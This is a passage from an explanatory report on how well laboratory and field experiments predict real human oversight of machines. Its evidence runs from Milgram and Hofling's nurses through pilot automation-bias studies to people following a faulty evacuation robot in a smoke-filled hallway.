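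Milgram's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much obedience disbelief could explain. Among participants who defied the experimenter, 62.5% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, compared with 47.9% of those who obeyed to the end. Since about 56% of participants defied him, the obedience rate was about 37% among full believers and 52% among everybody else, a smaller difference than Perry's ratio suggests. If everybody had behaved like the full believers, obedience across all the variations would have been 37% instead of 44%. Disbelief may well have inflated Milgram's rates, but on this estimate it doesn't explain most of the obedience.

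Even this estimate relies on what participants reported after the experiment. By then, those who had given every shock had a reason to remember having doubts, and those who had refused had a reason to remember having none. The recorded conversations have the same weakness.

Almost all of Milgram's participants showed signs of distress, and many said they feared for the learner. His defenders can also cite this as evidence that participants believed the experiment was real, since such reactions would be odd if they thought the learner was acting. But distress looks like weaker evidence of belief after a later experiment, in which participants were also distressed even though none could have believed the learner was real.

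### A learner everybody knew was unreal

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. The participants, 34 staff and students at University College London, wore 3D glasses in a room with screens for walls. They had a shock machine on the desk and a human experimenter beside them. They knew that the woman was not real, and she did not look realistic enough to be mistaken for a real person.

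Twenty-three participants could see and hear her throughout. She complained about the shocks, shouted for the experiment to stop, and slumped forward after the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her for only a few seconds at the start, then read her answers as text and received no protests. Towards the end she stopped answering, and the rules required participants to treat silence as a mistake and shock her for it.

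| | Learner visible (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Had wanted to stop before the end | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate, start of the questions to the end (beats per minute) | 74.4 to 78.0 | 82.0 to 78.7 |
| Median wait before declaring her first silence near the end "incorrect" | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Eight people who could see her repeated that unanswered question aloud, as though she might not have heard. Two admitted that they had stressed the right answers while reading aloud, to help her. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was also higher in the group that could see her, particularly during the later shocks.

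The two groups differed both in whether people could see the learner and in whether she protested, so the experiment can't separate those causes. The groups were small, and five of the 12 people who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's work well, although Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of this knowledge. Still, people were more reluctant to shock a victim who was present to them, as in Milgram's laboratory, which is evidence of relative validity.

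The obedience rates give no comparable evidence of absolute validity. In the London experiment, 17 of 23 participants (74%) gave every shock, which is not far from Milgram's 65%, but the situations were so different that the closeness is probably a coincidence. The London experimenter reminded worried participants that they could stop whenever they wanted, and the virtual learner protested much less violently than Milgram's actor. Three of the six people who stopped early refused only the last shock.

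The results also bear on the dispute about whether Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone. If people can sweat and hesitate even when they are certain that nobody is suffering, Milgram's participants could have been distressed without being convinced. Some of the London participants said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. Belief in a staged harm may therefore be a matter of degree, which a single question on a form measures only crudely.

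The London experiment suggests that oversight researchers can use virtual reality, which Holbrook and colleagues recommended, to create real tension without deceiving anyone. Participants' choices to stop or continue are harder to interpret. Stopping spared them some discomfort but saved nobody, and saving someone would be a real overseer's main reason to stop.

Researchers also disagree about why people continue. According to Jarrett (2017), the leading account is "engaged followership", in which people do harmful things because they believe in the cause, in this case science. Slater and colleagues mention another possibility, that participants took the experimenter's calm as a sign that everything was going to plan. If that is right, people should resist an authority more when they have relevant knowledge of their own. Two studies of hospital nurses provide some evidence on whether they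 do.

### A telephone call to the ward

Charles Hofling, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* in 1966. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty at American hospitals and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of harmless pills in the medicine cabinet, with a label that gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The order also broke hospital rules, because the nurses did not know the doctor and the drug was not on the approved list. An observer stopped each nurse before she could reach the patient.

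Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the overdose. The researchers had also described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students, and 31 of these 33 said they would refuse. JoVE presents the study as a contrast between written and genuine reactions. The two groups were different people, and the excessive dose was probably easier to notice in a written description than it was for a nurse on shift. Even so, an experiment that relied on the written answers would have wrongly predicted that almost all the nurses would refuse.

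The nurses did not know they were in a study, so the kind of suspicion that complicates Milgram's results is unlikely. In List's terms, the awareness and participation gaps disappear. But eleven years later Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried a similar order and got nearly the opposite result, so Hofling's 95% may not be the true rate of obedience on wards.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
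|---|---|---|
| Drug | Invented and unfamiliar | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never heard of | Used the name of a real doctor |
| Colleagues | Nurses could not consult them | Nurses could consult them |
| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both percentages are imprecise because the studies included so few nurses, but the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance. The new caller can't easily explain it, since a real doctor's name should have made the order more acceptable. The most plausible causes are the familiar drug and the presence of colleagues, although hospitals and nursing could also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

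Rank and Jacobson emphasised knowledge. A nurse who knew what an overdose of the drug would do could justify refusing by naming the harm to the patient, as Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* explains. With Astroten, all a nurse had was a number on a label, and she might have assumed that the doctor knew something the label did not. Colleagues could have helped in a different way, by confirming that the dose was wrong or by making it less awkward to challenge a doctor. (Company does not always help: bystanders may take their cue from one another to do nothing, and a junior pilot may give way to a captain.)

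The two studies cannot separate these explanations because the nurses' familiarity with the drug and their access to colleagues changed together. Separating them would take four groups of nurses, with a familiar or an unfamiliar drug and with or without colleagues to ask. A hospital that buys diagnostic software should teach its staff how the software fails if knowledge mattered more, and make sure that nobody has to review the software's output alone if colleagues mattered more.

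Both studies took place on wards with practising nurses, yet their rates differ by 84 percentage points. This supports List's warning about applying a field result from one setting to another. A laboratory study that reproduced the nurses' knowledge and their chance to ask for help might predict behaviour on a particular ward better than a field study of nurses who had neither.

### Rules and marks from a machine

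A machine can also be the authority. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people obey a pointless rule more readily when it comes from a person or from ChatGPT. The 977 American online participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

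Almost the same share of participants followed the rule whether ChatGPT (64.3%) or a human (63.9%) set it. Suri and colleagues had expected more participants to obey the human, but the two rates were equivalent in a test with a margin of 6.7 percentage points. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this did not make them less obedient overall.

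The human in this experiment was another online participant, with no expertise and no power over anyone. The result therefore puts ChatGPT on a par with a stranger, but does not show how it would compare with a doctor or a manager. Suri and colleagues limit their conclusion to abstract tasks without consequences.

Other people's opinions mattered more than the source of the rule. Participants also said whether they would follow the rule given how many others disapproved of breaking it, knowing that their answers could affect their pay. When hardly anyone disapproved, about 44% chose to comply, whether ChatGPT or a human had set the rule. When nearly everyone disapproved, 74% chose to comply with ChatGPT's rule and 80% with the human's. An overseer whose colleagues all accept the software's output might feel similar pressure to accept it, whatever their own opinion of the software.

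Professionals checking a machine's judgement come closer to real oversight. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on an exercise with five answers. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out a fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for half of the teachers, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 for the other half, so it was too lenient.

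| | Mark came from a colleague | Mark came from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark: average distance of the teacher's mark from the fair one | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient mark: average distance from the fair one | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction they made when the mark was labelled as human. Without that adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient mark, there was no statistically significant difference. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result, which concerns AI marks that are too low.

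Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because strictness made the algorithm look competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers gave their opinions of the marker only after grading, and they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient.

The label also had much less influence than the mark itself, so a school that worried only about deference to AI would miss most of the problem. The suggested 5 was three points away from the fair mark, and in all four groups the teachers' own marks were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points away on average. Some of that gap may reflect ordinary generosity or discretion, but teachers with a checklist left roughly half of the error in place even when a colleague had made it.

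No real student stood to lose anything, and the teachers' only reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity. Goulas and colleagues note that real marking involves ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make teachers either more or less reliant on an algorithm. Unlike Milgram's experiment, theirs had no one in the room insisting that participants obey. The closest equivalent in oversight would be a head teacher who tells staff to accept the software's marks, and neither of these experiments included one.

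### The cost of deceiving participants

Milgram's and Hofling's experiments depended on deception, as do many experiments on AI. Researchers often present hand-written answers as an AI's so that they can choose exactly when it errs. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) gives the example of Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who simulated an AI that was right about the ingredients of a meal 75% of the time. Other researchers use a real model but misdescribe it. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that their AI was 85% accurate, then showed them advice that was right 58.3% of the time. A participant who followed such advice too readily may have done so because they believed what the researchers said about its accuracy.

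Experimental economists avoid telling participants anything false, and their journals generally reject studies that do. Collins gives two reasons. People who suspect a trick may change their behaviour, which spoils the experiment, and people who later learn they were tricked may trust the next experimenter less. This loss of trust is a serious problem on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the same people take part in many studies.

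Suspicion can change an experiment's results in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming one. People who doubted the shocks in Milgram's experiments were more likely to obey, but in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, where a group of accomplices gave obviously wrong answers, people who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group. Someone who suspects that an AI's errors are planted might check its output more carefully than they would at work, or might stop caring because the decision affects nobody. Before revealing the deception, researchers can ask participants what they believed, which at least lets them compare the suspicious participants with the rest, though the answers can be hard to interpret, as they were in Milgram's questionnaires.

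Suri and colleagues avoided the problem by making their labels true. They asked 291 people whether they would impose the rule about the coins, and asked ChatGPT the same question 100 times. 28% of the people said yes, and ChatGPT said yes 45 times, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the rule to either. Collins argues that large language models have weakened the technical excuse for faking an AI, since a working one is now easy to obtain. But a researcher who uses a real AI has less control over how often it is wrong.

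## Automation errors by pilots alone and in crews

Researchers can control when a machine errs without lying about its quality by telling participants that it makes mistakes, but not when. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did this around the end of the 1990s in a series of experiments on automation bias in flying. They tested students on a simplified task and airline pilots in a simulator, alone and in pairs, so their results show how well one laboratory finding held up as the participants and setting became more realistic.

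### Students with and without an aid

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students each sat in a cubicle and "flew" an aircraft on a PC. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. They completed eight flights of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

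Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The experimenter warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
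| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 3% figure overstates how vigilant the unaided students were, because Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing one of the six unannounced events. The unaided students responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. But she scored both groups the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain the large difference between them.

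The aid still improved performance overall. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it got more than about 20% of events wrong, assuming students kept relying on it as much. Real cockpit systems fail far less often than that, so relying on them can help on average and still cause an accident.

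On average, the students underestimated the aid, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed it. It was 94% reliable at announcing events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but their average estimates of both figures were about 81 or 82%. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of .66 for commission errors and .44 for omission errors. But they said this after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they had done it.

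A student who follows a wrong instruction may have looked at the gauges and disbelieved them, or may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written emergency in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose between the two sources 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for each. They showed no overall preference for the computer and usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check.

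The written version showed students both readings, so they did not need to check. A researcher who had used only this questionnaire would have found no automation bias, just as one who had relied on the written answers of Hofling's nurses would have predicted almost no obedience. The students also chose the same way whether the nearest airport was close or far away, but they were in no danger themselves, so this is weak evidence of how people choose when they are.

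### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether a fire was real.

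Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected a possible argument for the shutdown, that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing one engine of several.

When explaining their decisions, some of them also tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for any organisation that assesses oversight by asking overseers to write down their reasons, because an overseer could honestly report a check that never happened.

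Unlike the students, the pilots knew from experience what a fire should look like on their instruments and could state the right rule for dealing with one. But this knowledge did not make them apply the rule, and the more experienced pilots were, if anything, more likely to miss problems that the automation did not report. They may have learned from years with reliable equipment that checking rarely finds a problem, though experienced pilots also differ from junior ones in age and training.

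The student finding therefore had relative validity in one important respect, because professionals also followed a machine when better evidence contradicted it. The percentages are not comparable, since the students' 65% came from six instructions to press a button and the pilots' near-100% came from one frightening message. The pilot study also had no group without automation. Another simulator study, mentioned in Aviation Today, did compare two kinds of equipment. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

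Even a realistic simulator does not put pilots in danger. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* points out that an instructor can reset a simulator after a failure, and that few airline pilots have enough experience of real emergencies to keep fear from affecting their performance. Pilots may also be more likely to believe a fire warning in a simulator, where they go to practise emergencies, than on a routine flight.

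### Does a second person help?

Airliners normally carry two pilots, and the usual argument for a second overseer comes from engineering. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent components will both fail only one time in a hundred (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*). But people who work together are not independent, because each knows the other is there.

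Skitka had 144 students do the task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, to test the effect of a second person. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that the pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If partners had watched independently and each had missed 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size.

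The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the lesson about automation bias made a statistically significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

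One explanation is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to doubt. A student who has learned about commission errors can check the gauge that the aid has just mentioned. To avoid an omission error, the student has to keep checking every gauge when nothing seems to be happening, and knowing about the problem does not make that less tiring.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same remedies with professional crews in a simulator. Neither the training nor the prompt to verify helped. The crews still made both kinds of error, and false memories of a fire persisted even when two people were present. Training students to be aware of automation bias had reduced one kind of error, but this laboratory effect did not carry over to professionals. The difference between the studies could be due to the people, the equipment or the events.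 The result is also a reason for caution about the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

The evidence that a second person doesn't reduce automation errors is weaker for professionals than for students. As Skitka notes, the simulator study tested only two-person crews, so researchers can compare them only with the solo pilots from earlier work. Unlike students, airline pilots also train together in crew resource management, which teaches them to draw on their colleagues' opinions and abilities. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace this training to accidents that investigators blamed on the crew.

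### Why two people may check less than one

The most thoroughly tested explanation is social loafing. Cymek and colleagues asked 36 people, nearly all students, to monitor a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. The automation made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening two sets of raw data. Half the participants believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined performance. A partition separated the two, and they were not allowed to talk.

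People who thought they had a partner fully checked 84.6 diagnoses on average, compared with 112.3 for people working alone. The gap widened over the session. If a diagnosis counts as checked when either partner verified it, the pairs checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

This does not show that the second person was useless. Two independent people who each checked as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137 diagnoses. By that estimate, the pairs lost about half of the possible gain to loafing. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

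A later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found a similar loss when participants shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback. They detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

Rank may also matter. A junior pilot who doubts a fire warning after the captain has accepted it has to challenge the captain as well as the warning. The student experiments could hardly test this, because Skitka assigned the roles of pilot and co-pilot at random, Cymek's participants couldn't speak to each other, and neither student in a pair could affect the other's career.

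Partners can also mislead each other when neither is loafing or deferring. A captain may take the first officer's silence to mean that the other indicators confirm a fire, while the first officer sees the captain reach for the controls and assumes the captain has already checked those indicators. Asking both pilots to state what they have checked could expose this misunderstanding, but it might not help a junior pilot who knows the captain is wrong and is afraid to say so.

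### Accountability in a laboratory and at an airline

If individual feedback stops people from loafing, making them answer for their decisions might too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held students accountable for different parts of the flight task. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same effect, apparently because people put their effort into what they expected to have to justify.

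Accountability worked less well on professional pilots. In the 1998 simulator study, telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and being careful might lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check more. The instruction may have added little because most pilots already felt a professional responsibility in the simulator.

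Students in such an experiment risk at most embarrassment in front of a stranger, whereas pilots can lose their jobs or licences. That threat could make pilots more careful. It could also make them more likely to follow every warning, because mistakes made against a machine's advice are harder to excuse.

Employers also hold people accountable for several things at once. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how managers and regulators control the resources workers get and sometimes place conflicting demands on them. An airline may tell its pilots that safety comes first but measure how many flights leave on time. Its pilots could then behave like the students who had to answer for their speed, even though the company asks for accuracy in its written policy.

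Airlines, unlike experimenters, learn mainly about errors that cause trouble. A pilot who follows a hundred correct instructions without checking them will probably never have to explain why, and may even save time.

### A partner called Bobby

Some recent experiments study shared responsibility using very simple tasks. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked people online to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Participants lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They worked alone in some rounds and with a partner called Bobby in others. Bobby, a simple program shown as a smiling cartoon face, could also stop the circle, but did so in no more than 30% of rounds.

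After each round, participants rated how much control they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the participants themselves had stopped the circle.

| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people) | 68.7 | not tested | 63.5 |
| Experiment 2 (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |

Participants felt less in control when Bobby could act, even though they had produced the result themselves. When Bobby only watched, their ratings did not differ significantly from those they gave when alone. Burke's thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, reports a similar drop whether participants thought their partner was a human, a robot or a computer program. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, people who played with a human partner felt less in control no matter how many points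 they lost, which suggests that they were not simply shifting the blame for bad results.

Le and colleagues also used an indirect measure of people's sense of causing an outcome. Participants reproduced the delay between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and a change in the circle's colour. People often perceive the gap between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, and in both experiments participants shortened the delay more when Bobby could act. Le and colleagues interpret this as a stronger unconscious sense of causing the outcome, the opposite of what the ratings suggest, but they acknowledge that researchers dispute the measure.

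Bobby's simplicity helps show that a partner can reduce people's sense of control without having any rank, expertise or shared history with them, but people who feel less control do not necessarily check less. In the first experiment, participants stopped the circle in 68% of rounds with Bobby and 82% without, but some of that drop occurred because Bobby had stopped it first. Bobby also could not question a decision, point out a mistake or ask for help, which are the main ways a good colleague makes a crew safer. The researchers told Dolan (2026, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*) that they did not test human partners for comparison.

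### Accidents and uneventful flights

Real crews make the kinds of error seen in simulators. In December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 crashed after its crew became preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that somebody had accidentally switched off the autopilot. Several people were in the cockpit, but they were attending to the same problem.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a typical approach speed is roughly 850 feet per minute. But they had left the autopilot in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate and hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport.

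The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) reported numerous accidents and near accidents that involved people's limits in monitoring automation, particularly when fatigue or a disrupted body clock made monitoring harder. Such cases show that automation errors happen where lives are at stake, and they include conditions that a short experiment leaves out.

But accident and incident reports can't show how often overseers fail. Ten reports of an unnoticed mode change could come from 20 occasions on which a crew needed to notice one, or from 20 million. Nobody files a report about a flight on which the pilots checked the mode and found it correct, or didn't check it and came to no harm. Researchers therefore can't use these reports to test whether the students' 41% or the pilots' near-100% is too high.

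Accident reports are an especially poor guide to the value of a second pilot. If co-pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, accident investigators would see only the hundredth, so the co-pilot would have failed in every case they examined. Airlines do not fly a share of their flights with one pilot for comparison, so there is no control group that could correct this impression.

Surveys can cover some uneventful flights. In one published in AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana asked pilots at a US airline how often they behaved in certain ways. One item was about failing to notice the automation's mode after a distraction, such as having to reprogram the flight computer for a late runway change. But pilots can report only the lapses they eventually discovered, and the false memories in Mosier's simulator study suggest they may sometimes remember checks they never made.

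## Following a faulty robot during a fire alarm

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology filled a hallway with artificial smoke and had a robot show people the way out. This was closer to a real emergency than a flight simulator, where pilots know that their engine is not really on fire. The participants were not full overseers, because they could only decide whether to follow the robot and could not correct or stop it. Following it in the wrong direction would be a commission error.

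### Smoke in the hallway

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the volunteers were mostly college students and that the researchers did not tell them what the study was about.

1. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led the participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some participants, it went into the wrong room first and circled twice.
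2. The participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed.
3. The researchers filled the hallway outside with smoke, which set off an alarm.
4. When the participant opened the door, the robot was there, lit up with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the participant had come in.

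Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people took part, but the researchers excluded two and another two stayed in the room, so the result may be 26 out of 28. Only 13 participants had seen the robot fail. If 80% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18.

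The researchers then tried more obvious failures on a few more people. In one follow-up, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants overall followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 of the original participants had followed it, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups did too.

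If the type of failure made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that all five people who didn't follow the robot were in the follow-ups. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Each follow-up had so few people that it is hard to conclude more. Most of the people whom the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but some of them waited where they were, so this does not mean that most entered the dark room.

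### The same robot on a screen

The researchers were surprised, because people in their screen-based studies had often abandoned a robot that failed. In an early screen-based study, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard asked 15 male students to escape from a virtual shopping mall seven times, six of those times with a robot pointing to one of three exits. Five students followed the robot all six times, and the other ten followed it at least twice. The robot always pointed to a real exit, so this study did not test how people respond to failure. But four students said they lost trust when it passed a marked exit and headed for one further away. The robot in the smoke-filled hallway also pointed away from a marked exit.

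*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two later experiments that did include failures. In both, online workers went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In the first experiment, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that shrank if they were slow. In the second, the researchers told 129 people to act as if they were in a real emergency and would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. A faulty robot either took a long detour or stopped somewhere with no exit in sight.

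*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes the screen study most like the physical one. A robot led online participants to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or by a detour. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

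| Setting | Followed the robot after good guidance | Followed the robot after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, money at stake | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Virtual maze, imagined survival at stake | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Virtual office | 71% of 56 people | 24% of 58 people |
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

The maze figures count only people who had chosen the robot the first time. They suggest that imagined danger made people less forgiving of a faulty robot, but the second experiment also used a different robot and countdown, so the danger may not be the reason.

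The virtual office failed to predict the physical result in either sense of validity, because both its percentages and its conclusion that a detour makes people much less likely to follow were wrong. If the true figure after poor guidance had been 24%, the chance of all 13 people following would have been about one in 100 million. However, since everyone followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly, a smaller loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. The physical participants may have trusted the bad robot less but still thought following it was their best option.

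The two experiments differed in several ways at once, any of which could have made people more willing to follow the robot in the building. The participants in the building were mostly students who could see smoke and hear an alarm, whereas the online workers read about an alarm at home. Just before the alarm, the online workers also had to say whether the robot had done a good job, which would have reminded anyone who had forgotten the detour. In the building, the smoke was in the hallway through which participants had entered, so it may have seemed sensible to leave another way.

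### Why did everyone follow?

The physical experiment had no group that faced the robot without smoke, so it can't show whether fear explains why people followed it. A later study at Pennsylvania State University shows that people will follow a properly working robot without smoke. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a smoke alarm went off without warning in a study of 112 people, about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition, in which 12 of 14 people followed. These robots had not failed beforehand, so the study can't show whether people must be frightened to follow one that has.

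Participants may also have followed out of politeness. They had agreed to follow a robot at the start and might have assumed that the researchers wanted them to continue. In the virtual office, participants were told that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on it, yet 71% followed the robot that had guided them well. Researchers could better assess the role of politeness by giving the same instruction to half the participants in a smoke-filled building. The three people who took the marked exit evidently felt free to leave the robot.

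Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment partly to rule out this explanation. A robot asks participants to lead it out of a building by any exit they like. In a second building it makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. For one group the robot then shuts down, which shows what people do without its advice. For the others it gives bad advice, eventually leading them towards the gunman and away from nearby exits. Holbrook and colleagues say that people took the crisis seriously and behaved much as they had in earlier physical studies, but they do not report what percentage followed the robot.

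A third possibility is that participants thought a university would not put them in danger. If so, they were right, since Georgia Tech's own Fire Safety Office supported the research. Some may have realised that the fire was staged, much as some of Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm in a real laboratory, and only 20% of participants said they had thought it was part of the study. That is the best available indication of how many people doubt a staged alarm. If the figure was similar at Georgia Tech, disbelief would explain about five of the 26 people who followed the robot.

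Other participants may have believed in the fire but assumed that somebody had tested the robot. One person in the maze experiments did not trust the robot but did trust its programmers. The experiment is a better guide to real oversight if people followed the robot for this reason than if they thought the fire was fake. Many real overseers also assume that somebody has tested the system, as when a loan officer supposes that the bank checked its scoring software before buying it. A participant who thought the fire was fake might behave quite differently in a real one.

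People may also have followed the robot simply because it was the brightest sign in a smoky hallway. The virtual office experiment provides some evidence against this. After the robot had led people on a detour, they were more likely to follow it in the emergency if a speech bubble above it contained an apology, a promise to guide them better this time, or a claim that its exit was closer. An empty bubble had no significant effect. Robinette and colleagues concluded that people responded to the words rather than to the extra attention the bubble drew. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, similarly found in a simulation that explanations made people more willing to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way.

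But an empty bubble on a screen is much less striking than a robot with red lights and waving arms. A more direct test would replace the robot with an equally bright arrow. If people followed the arrow just as often, the experiment would reveal little about trust in robots.

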